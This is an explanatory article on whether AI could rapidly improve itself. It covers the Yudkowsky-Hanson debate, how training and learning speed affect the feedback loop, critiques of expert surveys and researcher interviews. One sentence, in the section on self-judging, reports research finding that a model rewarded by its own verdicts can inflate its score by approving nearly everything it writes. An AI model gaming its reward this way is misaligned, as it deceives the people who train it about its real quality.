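# Could AI rapidly improve itself? Why researchers disagree, and whether learning speed is the bottleneck

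## What is being claimed, and where learning comes into it

In recursive self-improvement, AI does the work that produces better AI, which then does that work better still. Some researchers expect this to end in an intelligence explosion, an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. The idea goes back to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), in which the statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design even better machines, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow.

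Good's premises don't guarantee an intelligence explosion. If each generation of machines adds half as much ability as the one before, with gains of 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, the total gain never exceeds 20. Or each generation might take twice as long to build as the last. In both cases machines keep designing better machines, but there is no explosion. The current dispute is about how much each round of improvement adds and how long a round takes.

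By late 2026, AI systems write most of the code at the companies that build them. At Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, they completed 26% of research and development work in August with only high-level human supervision. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, 22 authors, including scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic, judge that the resulting productivity gains are still too small to set off such an explosion, though newer systems are probably getting close (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026).

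### Three claims under one name

People use the phrase "self-improving AI" for three claims that can be true or false separately.

One claim is that an AI will read its own program, find the flaws and rewrite it. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated a version of this in 2008 blog posts, later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Yudkowsky had in mind a machine that could redesign itself "right down to the level of machine code". Such a machine could benefit from an idea soon after having it, since a rewritten program can run at once. But self-editing does not guarantee runaway improvement. A compiler, which turns source code into machine instructions, can compile a faster version of itself. The faster version produces exactly the same output, so compiling itself again brings no further gain.

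Another claim is that AI systems will do the research used to train their successors. The system doing this research may never change. It proposes a better training method, a company trains a new model with that method, and the new model takes over the research.

The broadest claim is that AI will speed up technology in general. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, describes a century of technological progress in just a few years. Rapid progress in AI would not automatically lead to this. Chan and colleagues point out that even a generally superhuman system would have to wait for scientific experiments, for supply chains of specialised materials and for regulators. A general speed-up also does not require machines that outthink people. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013)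 cites an economic model of Hanson's in which computers run copies of scanned human brains. No mind in that model is smarter than a human one, yet the world economy doubles within months.

### Why successors matter more than self-editing

For today's AI, the claim about successors is the most relevant one because of how these systems get their abilities. Nearly all leading systems are neural networks, which are very large mathematical functions with adjustable numbers called parameters. A big model has hundreds of billions of parameters or more. The hand-written code is short by comparison and contains no rules of grammar, chemistry or programming. The model learns these in training, when a procedure called a learning algorithm uses data to adjust the parameters little by little.

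Training comes in stages. The first and broadest is pre-training, in which the model processes an enormous amount of text and other data, split into tokens that are on average somewhat shorter than a word. At each point, the model predicts the next token. The learning algorithm compares this prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more likely. After trillions of tokens, the model has learned much of what the text contains.

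Reinforcement learning usually comes later. The model makes many attempts at a task, such as a mathematics problem with a checkable answer, and the algorithm adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The training data at this stage is largely synthetic, meaning that AI systems produce it, because it consists largely of the model's own attempts.

Models can also learn without changing their parameters, which is called in-context learning. For example, a user can paste the manual of an unfamiliar programming language into the prompt, and the model can start writing programs in it. This takes seconds, but the model can't use what it learned in later conversations unless someone stores it and supplies it again.

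An AI that opened the file of its own parameters would therefore find a huge list of unlabelled numbers. Researchers can trace what some groups of parameters do, but not well enough to add a broad new skill by editing the numbers directly. According to *recursive self improvement*, a reference entry on LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate took place, neural networks "would have a harder time self-improving" than a "seed AI", a system built to improve itself. That still looks right for direct editing, but it matters less than it once seemed to, because an AI can write training code, select data and set practice tasks, and let the learning algorithm find the numbers.

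The line between editing a model and building a successor blurs in one case, when a company keeps training a model it already has. The "successor" is then the old model with changed parameters. The improvement still has to come from learning, so the speed of learning matters to the argument.

### One turn of the loop

Suppose an AI system working as a researcher looks for a way to get more skill out of each token of text.

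It begins when the system reads earlier results and proposes a change to the learning algorithm. This step takes some compute (the computing hardware and the operations run on it), because the system has to run to think, but it takes little calendar time.

Next, the system tests the change by training one small model with it and another without it, then comparing them. Compute matters more at this step, and so does the difficulty of generalizing from small models, since a change that helps a small model may do nothing for one a thousand times larger. Chan and colleagues find mixed evidence on how serious this difficulty is. Small experiments may reveal little about the largest models, but researchers already make some useful extrapolations from very small experiments.

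Changes that survive go into a full training run, which needs enough data, in the form of text and practice tasks, and ties up a large stock of chips while it runs. Chan and colleagues put the longest current runs at three months or more. The data constraint varies by subject. In mathematics and programming, a model can generate attempts and check them quickly, and an AI doing AI research can likewise test a change and see the result. In biology, the feedback may have to come from slower and more expensive work in the real world.

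The run produces a new model, and people or other AI systems test it. Then the company redeploys it as a researcher, in as many copies as its chips can run. Chan and colleagues estimate that number for OpenAI with a simple division. The company has enough compute to generate about 10<sup>13</sup> tokens a day, and models produce about 500,000 tokens on a task that would occupy a human researcher for a working day:

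10<sup>13</sup> ÷ (5 × 10<sup>5</sup>) = 2 × 10<sup>7</sup>

That is 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million allowing for a tenfold error either way. The figure assumes that an expert-level AI would need no more compute to run than present systems do, and that all the compute goes to running researchers. In practice, experiments need the same chips, so a company could not run 20 million researchers and also give each one much compute for experiments.

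The time spent waiting for training matters as much as the number of AI researchers. If every turn included a three-month training run, the loop could turn at most four times a year. To fit years of progress into months, each turn would have to bring a very large gain, the runs would have to get shorter, or the AI researchers would have to keep improving a model between full runs. But Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that fine-tuning, a short round of further training for an existing model, takes much less time than training a new one. A change that only makes a model cheaper to run needs no new training in principle, so it can enlarge the AI workforce almost at once.

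Better chips would help too, but they arrive more slowly. Forethought estimates that putting a new chip technology into factories and producing a stock of chips takes many months, and that building new factories takes years. This is why researchers are interested in a software intelligence explosion, which would come from better algorithms, data and code while the stock of chips stays roughly fixed.

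### What "learning speed" can mean

When someone objects that AI learns too slowly for any of this, the objection can refer to different things:

- **Data needed.** A learner with high sample efficiency reaches a given level of skill from few examples.
- **Computation needed.** High training efficiency means that few operations are enough to train a model to a given level of capability.
- **Calendar time needed.** This is the number of days, months or years between the start of training and the finished skill.

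An invented example shows how they come apart. A common rule of thumb says that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token processed:

*C* ≈ 6*ND*

Here *C* is the number of operations, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens processed, counting repeats. Suppose two training runs for a model with 10 billion parameters reach the same level of skill. Run A reads a large collection of text once. Run B reads a quarter of that text eight times and uses four times as many chips.

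| | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Different tokens available | 1 trillion | 250 billion |
| Tokens processed | 1 trillion | 2 trillion |
| Operations | 6 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 1.2 × 10<sup>23</sup> |
| Chips | 100 | 400 |
| Calendar time | 20 days | 10 days |

Run B needs less data and finishes sooner, but it uses twice the computation. Whether it "learns faster" has no single answer.

Forethought estimates that a person's learning takes roughly 10<sup>24</sup> operations, and supposes that training the first AI at the level of top human experts might take 10<sup>29</sup>, a hundred thousand times more. Both numbers are rough, and the second is an assumption about a system that did not yet exist. Although AI training takes more computation, it takes months, while a person needs two decades or more to become an expert. The company can then copy the trained model as often as its chips allow,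 whereas every new human expert has to learn from the beginning.

Needing a lot of data slows the loop where new data has to come from people or the physical world, but much less where AI systems can produce and check the data themselves. So it does not show that the loop must be slow. Needing a lot of computation slows the loop most when the number of chips is fixed. Using less of one resource can also reduce the need for another. A method that halves the operations lets a company finish the same model in about half the time, or keep the three-month run and get a stronger model.

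AI researchers would also work on learning speed itself, as the researcher in the walk-through above did by trying to raise sample efficiency. People who think slow learning will keep limiting AI's self-improvement have to argue that this work will stay hard even for a very large AI workforce. Their opponents have to show that such a workforce would make learning faster.

### Yudkowsky and Hanson on what comes back

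In his 2013 paper, Yudkowsky turns Good's argument into a question about return on investment. He asks how much more intellectual work an AI can do after it has worked on improving its own intelligence.

The paper illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. In a reactor each neutron can split an atom and release more neutrons, and the number that matters, *k*, is how many new neutrons follow on average from each old one. Below 1 the reaction dies out, and above 1 it grows. Fermi's pile reached 1.0006, and its neutron count doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly only because a small share of the neutrons, about 0.6%, came out with a delay. With the same *k* from immediate neutrons alone, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky does not claim that an AI would behave like uranium. But the example separates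 the return on each cycle from the length of the cycle, and a forecast of an intelligence explosion needs both. (Current research uses a related number, *r*, for whether progress accelerates.)

Yudkowsky describes three scenarios that differ in the returns on reinvestment. In an "intelligence fizzle", the easy discoveries run out and each further gain takes exponentially more work, so reinvestment soon achieves almost nothing. In an "intelligence combustion", which Yudkowsky roughly attributes to Hanson, AI joins the world economy bit by bit and growth speeds up gradually. In an explosion, the returns are high and come back quickly. Yudkowsky favours the explosion, partly because of evidence from evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans did not take ten times as long as the step before it, so better brains were apparently not getting drastically harder to find. Humans have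 also never been able to use what they learn from science to give themselves bigger or faster brains, and an AI could do something similar.

Hanson replied in the 2008 debate that growth usually has dozens of causes that feed one another, along with forces that damp them, and that the result is nearly always steady exponential growth. Anyone can derive explosive growth by picking two factors that speed each other up and leaving out the rest. His test case was Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, whose team in the 1960s set out to build computer tools that would help it build better tools. The team was brilliant and its ideas were right, but it never became radically productive, even at improving its own tools. Hanson argued that useful tools depend on thousands of small insights that a large community accumulates.

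In *Foom Debate, Again*, Hanson also argues from history that one more new factor is unlikely to cause a sudden, lasting jump in the overall growth rate. Many new factors have affected growth over the past few million years, but such jumps happened only three times, with the arrival of humans, farming and industry. Hanson calls this evidence weak, and it must be, since it rests on only three cases. It is also of little use for predicting the effect of a factor that acts on the researchers themselves.

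The two disagreed directly about learning. Yudkowsky held that a well-designed mind would do "more with less sensory data and fewer computing operations" than a human, so a few programmers acting as teachers, and later the data available online, would be enough. On this view, intelligence is mostly architecture, the design that makes learning possible. Hanson granted that evolution had probably left large improvements in architecture to be found. But that left open how much of a mind's power comes from its architecture rather than its content, the knowledge it has accumulated, and how quickly a machine could find the improvements.

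The systems that companies have built since then fit Hanson's view better on this point, because their abilities come from trillions of tokens of human writing and very large amounts of compute. But they are evidence only about the learning algorithms people have found so far, and Yudkowsky's claim was about what a good design could do. The human brain is a reason to think that better designs exist, since it becomes expert after far less text than any leading model is trained on.

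## How to read the surveys of AI researchers

Yudkowsky and Hanson spoke only for themselves. The usual evidence for what AI researchers in general think is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which the research group AI Impacts and its collaborators ran in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Three of its questions concern an intelligence explosion. They differ slightly from the question of whether AI will rapidly improve itself, although writers often quote the answers as forecasts that it will.

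### Who took part and what they answered

The survey goes to researchers who recently published at leading AI conferences, whatever their specialty. In 2016 and 2022 these were the machine learning conferences NeurIPS and ICML. AI Impacts contacted about 4,271 of these researchers in 2022, and 738 replied (17%). In 2023 it added three conferences and a journal, wrote to 18,459 working email addresses and got 2,778 replies (15%). Each person saw a random subset of the questions, so only about 300 people that year answered each question about an intelligence explosion.

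In one of them, AI Impacts asked respondents to judge an argument. The argument was that if "AI systems do nearly all research and development", improvements in AI will speed up technological progress, including progress in AI itself. In under five years, this cycle "could cause technological progress to become more than an order of magnitude faster" (more than ten times faster). Respondents were asked "How likely do you find this argument to be broadly correct?" and chose from five probability ranges.

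The other two questions are about what follows high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which AI reaches when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents had to assume that HLMI will exist at some point. One group estimated the chance that "global technological improvement will dramatically increase (e.g. by a factor of ten)" because of machine intelligence within two years of HLMI, and within thirty. Another group estimated the chance, for the same two periods, that there will be machine intelligence "vastly better than humans at all professions", meaning "vastly more capable or vastly cheaper".

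The 2016 and 2022 results below come from AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), and the 2023 results come from its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). The figures for the argument are shares of respondents, and those for the other questions are medians (the middle answer when all answers are put in order).

| Question | Answer | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
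| Is the argument broadly correct? | Quite unlikely (0–20%) | 25% | 20% | 23% |
| | Unlikely (21–40%) | 24% | 26% | 24% |
| | About even chance (41–60%) | 22% | 21% | 24% |
| | Likely (61–80%) | 17% | 26% | 20% |
| | Quite likely (81–100%) | 12% | 7% | 9% |
| Will technology advance dramatically faster? | Median chance within 2 years of HLMI | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| | Median chance within 30 years of HLMI | 80% | 80% | 80% |
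| Will machines be vastly better than humans? | Median chance within 2 years of HLMI | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| | Median chance within 30 years of HLMI | 50% | 60% | 60% |

These answers barely changed in seven years, but the combined forecast for HLMI moved from a 50% chance by 2060 in the 2022 survey to a 50% chance by 2047 in the 2023 survey (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). ChatGPT came out between the two surveys. Researchers as a group apparently changed their minds about when human-level AI would arrive, but not about how quickly things would change afterwards.

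### Where the 53% comes from

A popular summary of the 2023 survey is that most AI researchers think an intelligence explosion at least as likely as not. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?*, an article for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with risks from AI, wrote that "53% of respondents thought an intelligence explosion was at least 50% likely". The number is the sum of the top three bands for the argument:

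9% + 20% + 24% = 53%

The last of these, "about even chance", is a problem because it runs from 41% to 60%. Researchers who thought the argument 45% likely to be correct would have chosen the same answer as those who thought it 55% likely. The share who put it at 50% or more is therefore between 29%, if everyone in the middle band meant less than 50%, and 53%, if nobody did. AI Impacts more carefully described the equivalent sum for 2022, 54%, as the share who gave a probability above 40%.

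Someone with the opposite leaning could add up the bottom three bands and report, just as accurately, that 71% of researchers do not consider the argument likely to be correct. With 299 answers, the margin of error on 53% is about six percentage points either way, so the survey does not establish a majority even for "above 40%".

The bigger problem is that respondents were judging an argument with a condition in it. It begins with AI doing nearly all research and development, and a researcher can accept what follows while doubting that this will happen soon. Take someone who thinks the argument 70% likely to be correct but sees only a 30% chance that AI will do nearly all research by 2050. The chance of an explosion starting by then would be about

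0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21

or 21%. This person belongs to the 53% and doesn't expect an explosion by mid-century.

Hastings-Woodhouse mentions the condition but describes it as AI automating "the majority of R&D", which is much weaker than "nearly all". Suppose AI makes 60% of the work instantaneous, and people still have to do the other 40% at their old speed. A project that took ten months now takes four, so research goes only 2.5 times faster. If AI can't speed up the human part, research can go more than ten times faster only if that part took less than 10% of the original working time. In practice the limit is less strict, because people could move to the tasks that AI can't do. But a respondent could easily accept the argument for "nearly all" and reject it for "the majority". The word "could" also makes the argument easier to accept, because it means the argument claims only that a feedback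 loop might speed up technology tenfold.

The argument also concerns technology in general, not an AI rewriting its own program or a speed-up in AI progress alone. Someone who expects AI progress to become much faster within a few years, but not the rest of technology, would naturally answer "unlikely". So the 53% overstates how many researchers expect a general explosion, but the share who expect a software intelligence explosion could be lower or higher than 53%.

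### Two years or thirty

The median researcher gave a 20% chance of dramatically faster technological progress within two years of HLMI, and an 80% chance within thirty years. For vastly superhuman machines, the chances were 10% and 60%. Sceptics can therefore cite the two-year figures, while people who expect an explosion can cite the thirty-year ones. Even the people who ran the survey have summarised it in different ways. AI Impacts quoted only the thirty-year medians in its summary of the 2022 results. In their 2025 article, Grace and colleagues gave both periods and concluded that "the median participant did not overall expect an intelligence explosion", though with "substantial credence" in the possibility.

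The thirty-year answers say little about speed. If the rate of technological improvement rises tenfold over thirty years at a steady pace, it grows by a factor of

10<sup>1/30</sup> ≈ 1.08

each year, or about 8%. That would be an enormous change by historical standards, but a gradual one. A tenfold rise in two years requires a factor of about 3.2 each year. Both count as a "yes" within thirty years. Anyone who uses the 80% as evidence for a fast takeoff is counting slow scenarios along with fast ones.

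The two-year answers have the opposite defect, because a rise that took four years could miss the deadline despite being very fast by any ordinary standard. The two years also start late, at HLMI, when machines can do *every* task better and more cheaply than human workers, including surgery and house wiring. AI could take over AI research years before that. HLMI might then itself be a product of the explosion, with much of the acceleration already over when the two years begin. It is unclear how a respondent who had this in mind should have answered.

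A 20% chance is large enough to take seriously, and half of the respondents gave at least that chance to a change that would transform the world economy within two years.

Oddly, the table also shows that respondents considered a tenfold speed-up more likely than vastly superhuman machines over both periods. Many of them may imagine the speed-up coming from very large numbers of AI workers who are about as good as people, much as in Hanson's model of copied human brains. But different people answered the two questions, and "vastly cheaper" machines were supposed to count as vastly better, so an AI that matched a human engineer at a thousandth of the cost would qualify. Some respondents may have overlooked the part about cost, which was in brackets.

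### How much the wording changes the answer

AI Impacts tested how much wording affects researchers' forecasts of human-level AI. It asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people (HLMI), and others when machines would be able to do the same for every *occupation* ("full automation of labor"). An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. In the 2023 survey, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of machines reaching this level by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations.

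Grace and colleagues do not know what causes this 69-year gap, but they point out that the two sets of questions also differed in other ways. Only the people asked about tasks were told to assume that science continues without major disruption. The people asked about occupations first had to estimate dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then had to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. They may have given later dates for all occupations because they had just pictured the hardest case.

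The format of the question also affected the forecasts. AI Impacts asked half of the respondents for the year by which HLMI would have a 50% chance of arriving, and the other half for the chance that it would arrive by certain years. The 50% point was 17 years away in the first format and 34 years away in the second.

Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, treated tasks and occupations as two versions of one question and gave them equal weight. He also took the median of the individual forecasts, where AI Impacts had taken the mean, and found a 50% chance of automation by 2073. The researchers disagreed widely. For automation by 2048, a quarter of them gave a chance below 1% and another quarter gave a chance above 60%. For occupations, the answers for 2080 and 2100 formed two large clusters, one near 0% and one near 100%, so very few researchers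 gave an answer close to the average.

Readers rarely see both of the 2023 survey's dates for human-level AI. Adamczewski looked at 20 papers that cited the survey and found seven that reported a date. Six gave only the date for tasks, and one also gave the much later date for occupations.

AI Impacts did not test the wording of the explosion questions in the same way. It asked three different questions rather than one question in three wordings, so nobody knows how much rephrasing would change the median of 20%. Given what happened with tasks and occupations, it would be unwise to treat the difference between 20% and, say, 35% as meaningful. The answers have been steady since 2016, but that is weak evidence that the wording is unbiased, because a biased wording can produce the same bias every time.

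### The people who did not reply

With a response rate of 15%, the opinions of the other 85% matter a great deal. Suppose that 29% of those who replied consider the explosion argument likely, as in 2023, but only 20% of those who didn't reply would have said the same. The figure for everyone would be

0.15 × 29% + 0.85 × 20% ≈ 21%

Critics have suggested several ways the two groups could differ. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that such surveys may contain too many researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. Others suspect that people who worry about AI catastrophe are keener to take part. Margaret Mitchell, the chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that AI Impacts was still leaving out the main conferences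 for research on AI and ethics. A better response rate would not fix that, because researchers who publish only at those conferences would not be on the list.

Katja Grace, who leads the survey, answered the critics in October 2025. As Grace (2025), in *FAQ*, explains, the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so most people could not have decided whether to take part on the basis of their views about risk. The team offered $50 for taking part. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, so few people can have left in annoyance at what they found. A response rate of 15% is also respectable for a survey of this size, since an analysis of 199 surveys suggests that about 10% is normal with more than 20,000 invitations. (The 2016 rate was somewhat higher.)

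Grace's best evidence that activists did not produce the survey's median risk estimate is a comparison within the sample. The median estimate of the chance that AI leads to human extinction or something similarly bad was 5%, both for the whole sample and for people who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. People in the second group are unlikely to have joined to promote a cause.

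This is a good answer to the charge about extinction risk, which is what most critics had in mind, but it doesn't necessarily apply to the explosion questions. A researcher who isn't worried about extinction can still have strong opinions about how fast AI will progress, and enthusiasm for fast progress might lead some to fill in a survey on "the future of AI progress". AI Impacts has published the anonymised answers, so anyone could repeat Grace's comparison for the explosion questions, though the result would be rough because each question got about 300 answers.

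The known differences in who replied don't all bias the results in the same direction. People who took their first degree in Asia were 84% as likely to reply as the average person contacted, and they expect HLMI sooner, so the published dates may be slightly too late. Women were about 66% as likely to reply and expect less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. Researchers with more than 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to reply.

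Grace and colleagues also report that only 7.6% of respondents had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI might arrive. They offer this as evidence that the sample wasn't full of people with an ideological stake, which it is. But it also means that most of these AI experts were giving fairly quick answers about a subject they had seldom considered. The survey is better evidence of what a broad group of researchers finds plausible than of how fast AI would improve.

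### Newer panels

The 2023 answers are now three years old. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, and in October 2025 Grace said the results were "coming soon". They do not seem to have appeared yet.

The main newer source is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict. The panel includes AI scientists, people from industry, economists, policy researchers and "superforecasters", who have strong prediction records. Panellists answer new questions every month, so the institute can track how their views change and, in time, see who was right.

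In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute devoted a round of questions to the idea that AI-driven research could set off an explosion in AI capabilities. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports forecasts of things that might accompany an explosion, such as coding scores, hiring of junior staff, company valuations and the growth of data centres. The median expert expected the value of top AI companies per employee to rise by about 40% by the end of 2030. That rise seems too small for an explosion, but valuations also depend on interest rates, competition and whether investors are in a bubble. These forecasts therefore cannot replace a direct question about the feedback loop.

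In the coding forecast, the median expert predicted that the best model would solve 14% of the hard problems on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one quarter's problems. In spring 2026, the panel forecast the length of software task that AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The median forecast was 3.4 hours, and a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3.1 hours while the survey was still open. Experts who underestimate progress this often may well be too conservative about an explosion too, but a coding test does not measure how much each round of AI research would add to the next.

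That spring round also covered artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the institute defined as a commercial system that beats 90% of professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the median expert's date as 2050. Like the 53%, this date is conditional. It applies only if most of the panel agrees before 2100 that AGI exists, which the experts gave an 80% chance. Combining the two medians puts the chance of AGI by 2050 at roughly 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%.

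The panellists have also raised their expectations of AI's impact by 2040. On their scale, electricity is a level 8 technology, agriculture a 9 and the rise of humans a 10. Among people who answered in both summer 2025 and spring 2026, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. In spring the experts gave a 35% chance in total to levels 9 and 10. That is high, given that agriculture and the rise of humans are two of the three events that Hanson counts as lasting jumps in economic growth. But the scale measures how much a technology changes society, and AI could change it that much without any feedback loop.

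LEAP had a version of the 53% problem too. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* originally reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, a scenario in which AI compresses years of research into days or weeks. In fact, the panellists had predicted what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid" when asked at the end of 2030 which scenario best described what had happened. Someone certain that progress will be moderate would also answer 23% if they expected about a quarter of their colleagues to exaggerate. The institute corrected the text after readers pointed this out.

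The survey question closest to this dispute is in *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025), a pilot study by the Forecasting Research Institute and METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Forecasters estimated the chance that AI progress would become more than three times as fast if AI matched top human researchers on a range of AI research tasks by 2027. Both the condition and the outcome concern AI research rather than technology in general. But only eight experts and ten superforecasters took part, far too few to represent the field.

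### What the answers leave out about learning

The three explosion questions in the AI Impacts survey record researchers' answers but not their reasons. A researcher who ticked "unlikely" may think that AI learns too slowly from data, that new ideas are getting harder to find, that there won't be enough chips, or that laboratory experiments can't go much faster. The researcher could even expect progress in AI to explode, but not progress in other technology. The survey therefore can't support or refute the claim that researchers doubt a fast takeoff *because of* learning speed.

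In its 2023 survey, AI Impacts also asked when AI would be able to beat human novices at half of a set of Atari video games after only 20 minutes of play. Grace and colleagues say this would take substantial progress in sample efficiency, and respondents as a group gave it at least a 50% chance of being feasible within ten years. This is weak evidence that they didn't regard slow learning as a permanent obstacle, at least in simple games. But AI Impacts didn't ask them whether faster learning would make an intelligence explosion more likely.

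LEAP collects written explanations. In spring 2026 it asked what would enable or block AGI by 2040, but the institute's summary does not include the answers. LEAP's explanations concern AGI and its effects more than the feedback loop, so interviews from 2025 are the most direct evidence of researchers' reasons.

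## The reasons researchers give in interviews

In August and September 2025, Severin Field interviewed 25 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each about whether AI will automate AI research and what would follow. The results are in Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*.

The team invited 182 people, and 25 (about 14%) agreed. Seven had written papers that turned up in searches for phrases such as "recursive self-improvement". Eight came from workshops at machine learning conferences, including one on self-improving models, and ten through earlier participants' recommendations and contacts from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. Of the 25, seven worked at a frontier company (here OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI), four used to work at one, and nine were academics, including five PhD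 students. The remaining five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits.

Field read the transcripts, looked for recurring themes and counted how many transcripts contained each one. Nobody repeated this independently. For a few broader questions, such as whether a participant saw a clear path to automated AI research, Anthropic's Claude sorted the transcripts into categories.

### What could get in the way

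Participants raised compute as a possible limit in 11 interviews and data in 5. Some thought engineers could overcome the compute limit by building more, while others thought physical limits might rule out an explosion. One company researcher saw no limit "other than maybe data", which this person thought would determine how far self-improvement could go.

Field and colleagues' list of constraints doesn't include low sample efficiency. The interviews were open conversations, so the counts only cover what people brought up, and more interviewees might have agreed that AI learns too slowly if asked. But slow learning does not seem to have been the first objection they thought of.

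Fifteen participants distinguished having research ideas from carrying them out, and they often expected the ideas to be harder to automate. Many said that AI lacks creativity. Two thought the real problem was telling good ideas from bad ones, because AI can easily produce lots of ideas. One PhD student pointed out that most research ideas are mediocre, a few matter enormously, and even experts with decades of experience struggle to pick out those few. Models tend to learn what is typical in their data, so they may be especially bad at spotting the exceptional ones. This objection is about learning, but more data of the same kind would not obviously solve it.

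Sixteen of the 25 transcripts contain technical doubts about explosive growth, but only two researchers clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself. (Elsewhere the paper says that all but one accepted the possibility, so the number depends on what counts as dismissing it.) A later article, *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026), reports that 12 of the 21 people who clearly addressed the question expected current trends to continue until AI can match human AI researchers. Since 12 and 16 add up to 28, at least three of the 25 expected this and also had doubts about explosive growth. The two views are compatible, because even if AI could do all the work of today's researchers, a shortage of chips could still slow progress, or new ideas could become harder to find.

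### The bootstrapping level

One company researcher argued that self-improvement depends on a model reaching a "bootstrapping level", where it can judge its own answers. The researcher said that until fairly recently, models could not even rank their answers. Once a model can judge them, the work no longer has to wait for people to check it, so human time stops being a major limit.

To see why judging matters, suppose a model gets 40% of its answers to a set of problems right. It writes many answers, keeps the ones it thinks are correct and trains on those. If its judgement is no better than chance, 40% of the answers it keeps will be correct, and it has gained nothing. But if it accepts 80% of its correct answers and only 20% of its wrong ones, the correct share of what it keeps is

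(0.4 × 0.8) ÷ (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2) ≈ 73%

The model now has training data that is much better than its usual work, and no person had to check it.

In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured this kind of gain in several families of models. The smallest models gained almost nothing from judging their own answers to mathematics problems, even though they solved some of the problems, which fits the idea of a threshold. With some ways of judging, models pre-trained with more compute gained more relative to their room for improvement. But when the researchers repeated the cycle, the gain fell to about zero within a handful of rounds, however capable the model was, and the answers became less varied. This suggests that a model can pass the threshold and still stop improving.

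Those models are now old, but later work also suggests that judging is hard to get right. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) found that training a model to answer better did not make it better at checking its answers, although training it to check did improve its answers. So companies may have to train models to judge, rather than wait for the ability to appear. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) describes a danger in using a model's own verdicts as its reward. The model can raise its score by becoming more lenient, until it approves nearly everything it writes.

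Having a model judge its answers again and again helps only up to a point. Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation*, had two small models write 128 answers to each problem and pick the best. If a model ranks a wrong answer above a right one with probability *p*, the error splits into two parts:

*p* = *p*<sup>2</sup> + *p*(1 − *p*)

The *p*(1 − *p*) part comes from inconsistency, which shrinks when the model scores the answers many times and averages the scores. The *p*<sup>2</sup> part comes from systematic misjudgement. If the model gets a pair wrong 10% of the time, averaging usually corrects the mistake, but if it gets the pair wrong 90% of the time, averaging makes the mistake almost certain. Buvanesh and colleagues estimate that systematic misjudgement would account for 91% to 99% of the error as compute grows. Even with their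 best method, the models picked a correct answer 14 percentage points less often than perfect selection would have.

Leading models judge better than these small ones, but they don't always succeed on the first attempt either. On Terminal-Bench 4, a test of computer tasks, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scores 21 points higher when one success in five attempts is enough. A model that could reliably recognise its successful attempts would gain those points without getting better at the tasks themselves.

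*From AGI to ASI* (2026) suggests that self-improvement may fizzle out partly because high-quality evaluation can't be scaled up fast enough. An AI doing AI research can also test its ideas by experiment, so it could make progress even with poor judgement about which experiments to run, but it would waste a lot of compute on bad ideas.

### Why companies and universities disagree

Most of the company researchers saw a fairly clear path to automated AI research. Academics were more divided, and several thought it would require conceptual breakthroughs. The exceptions included a professor who saw no obstacle to automating a PhD student's work and a company researcher who expected gradual change that everyone could observe.

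Company researchers tend to think academics are too far from the work. A former company researcher said that people inside the labs remember the arguments made two and four years ago against further progress, and that those arguments "just turned out to be false". Companies also encourage staff to discuss recursive self-improvement, while one PhD student said that someone who raises it in academia risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

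Academics described scepticism as part of their culture, after decades of AI falling short of its promoters' promises. One professor said that academics who don't criticise look as if they don't know enough. More sceptical participants pointed out that companies answer to investors and have an incentive to exaggerate. Company researchers mentioned that strong believers often leave academia to join the labs.

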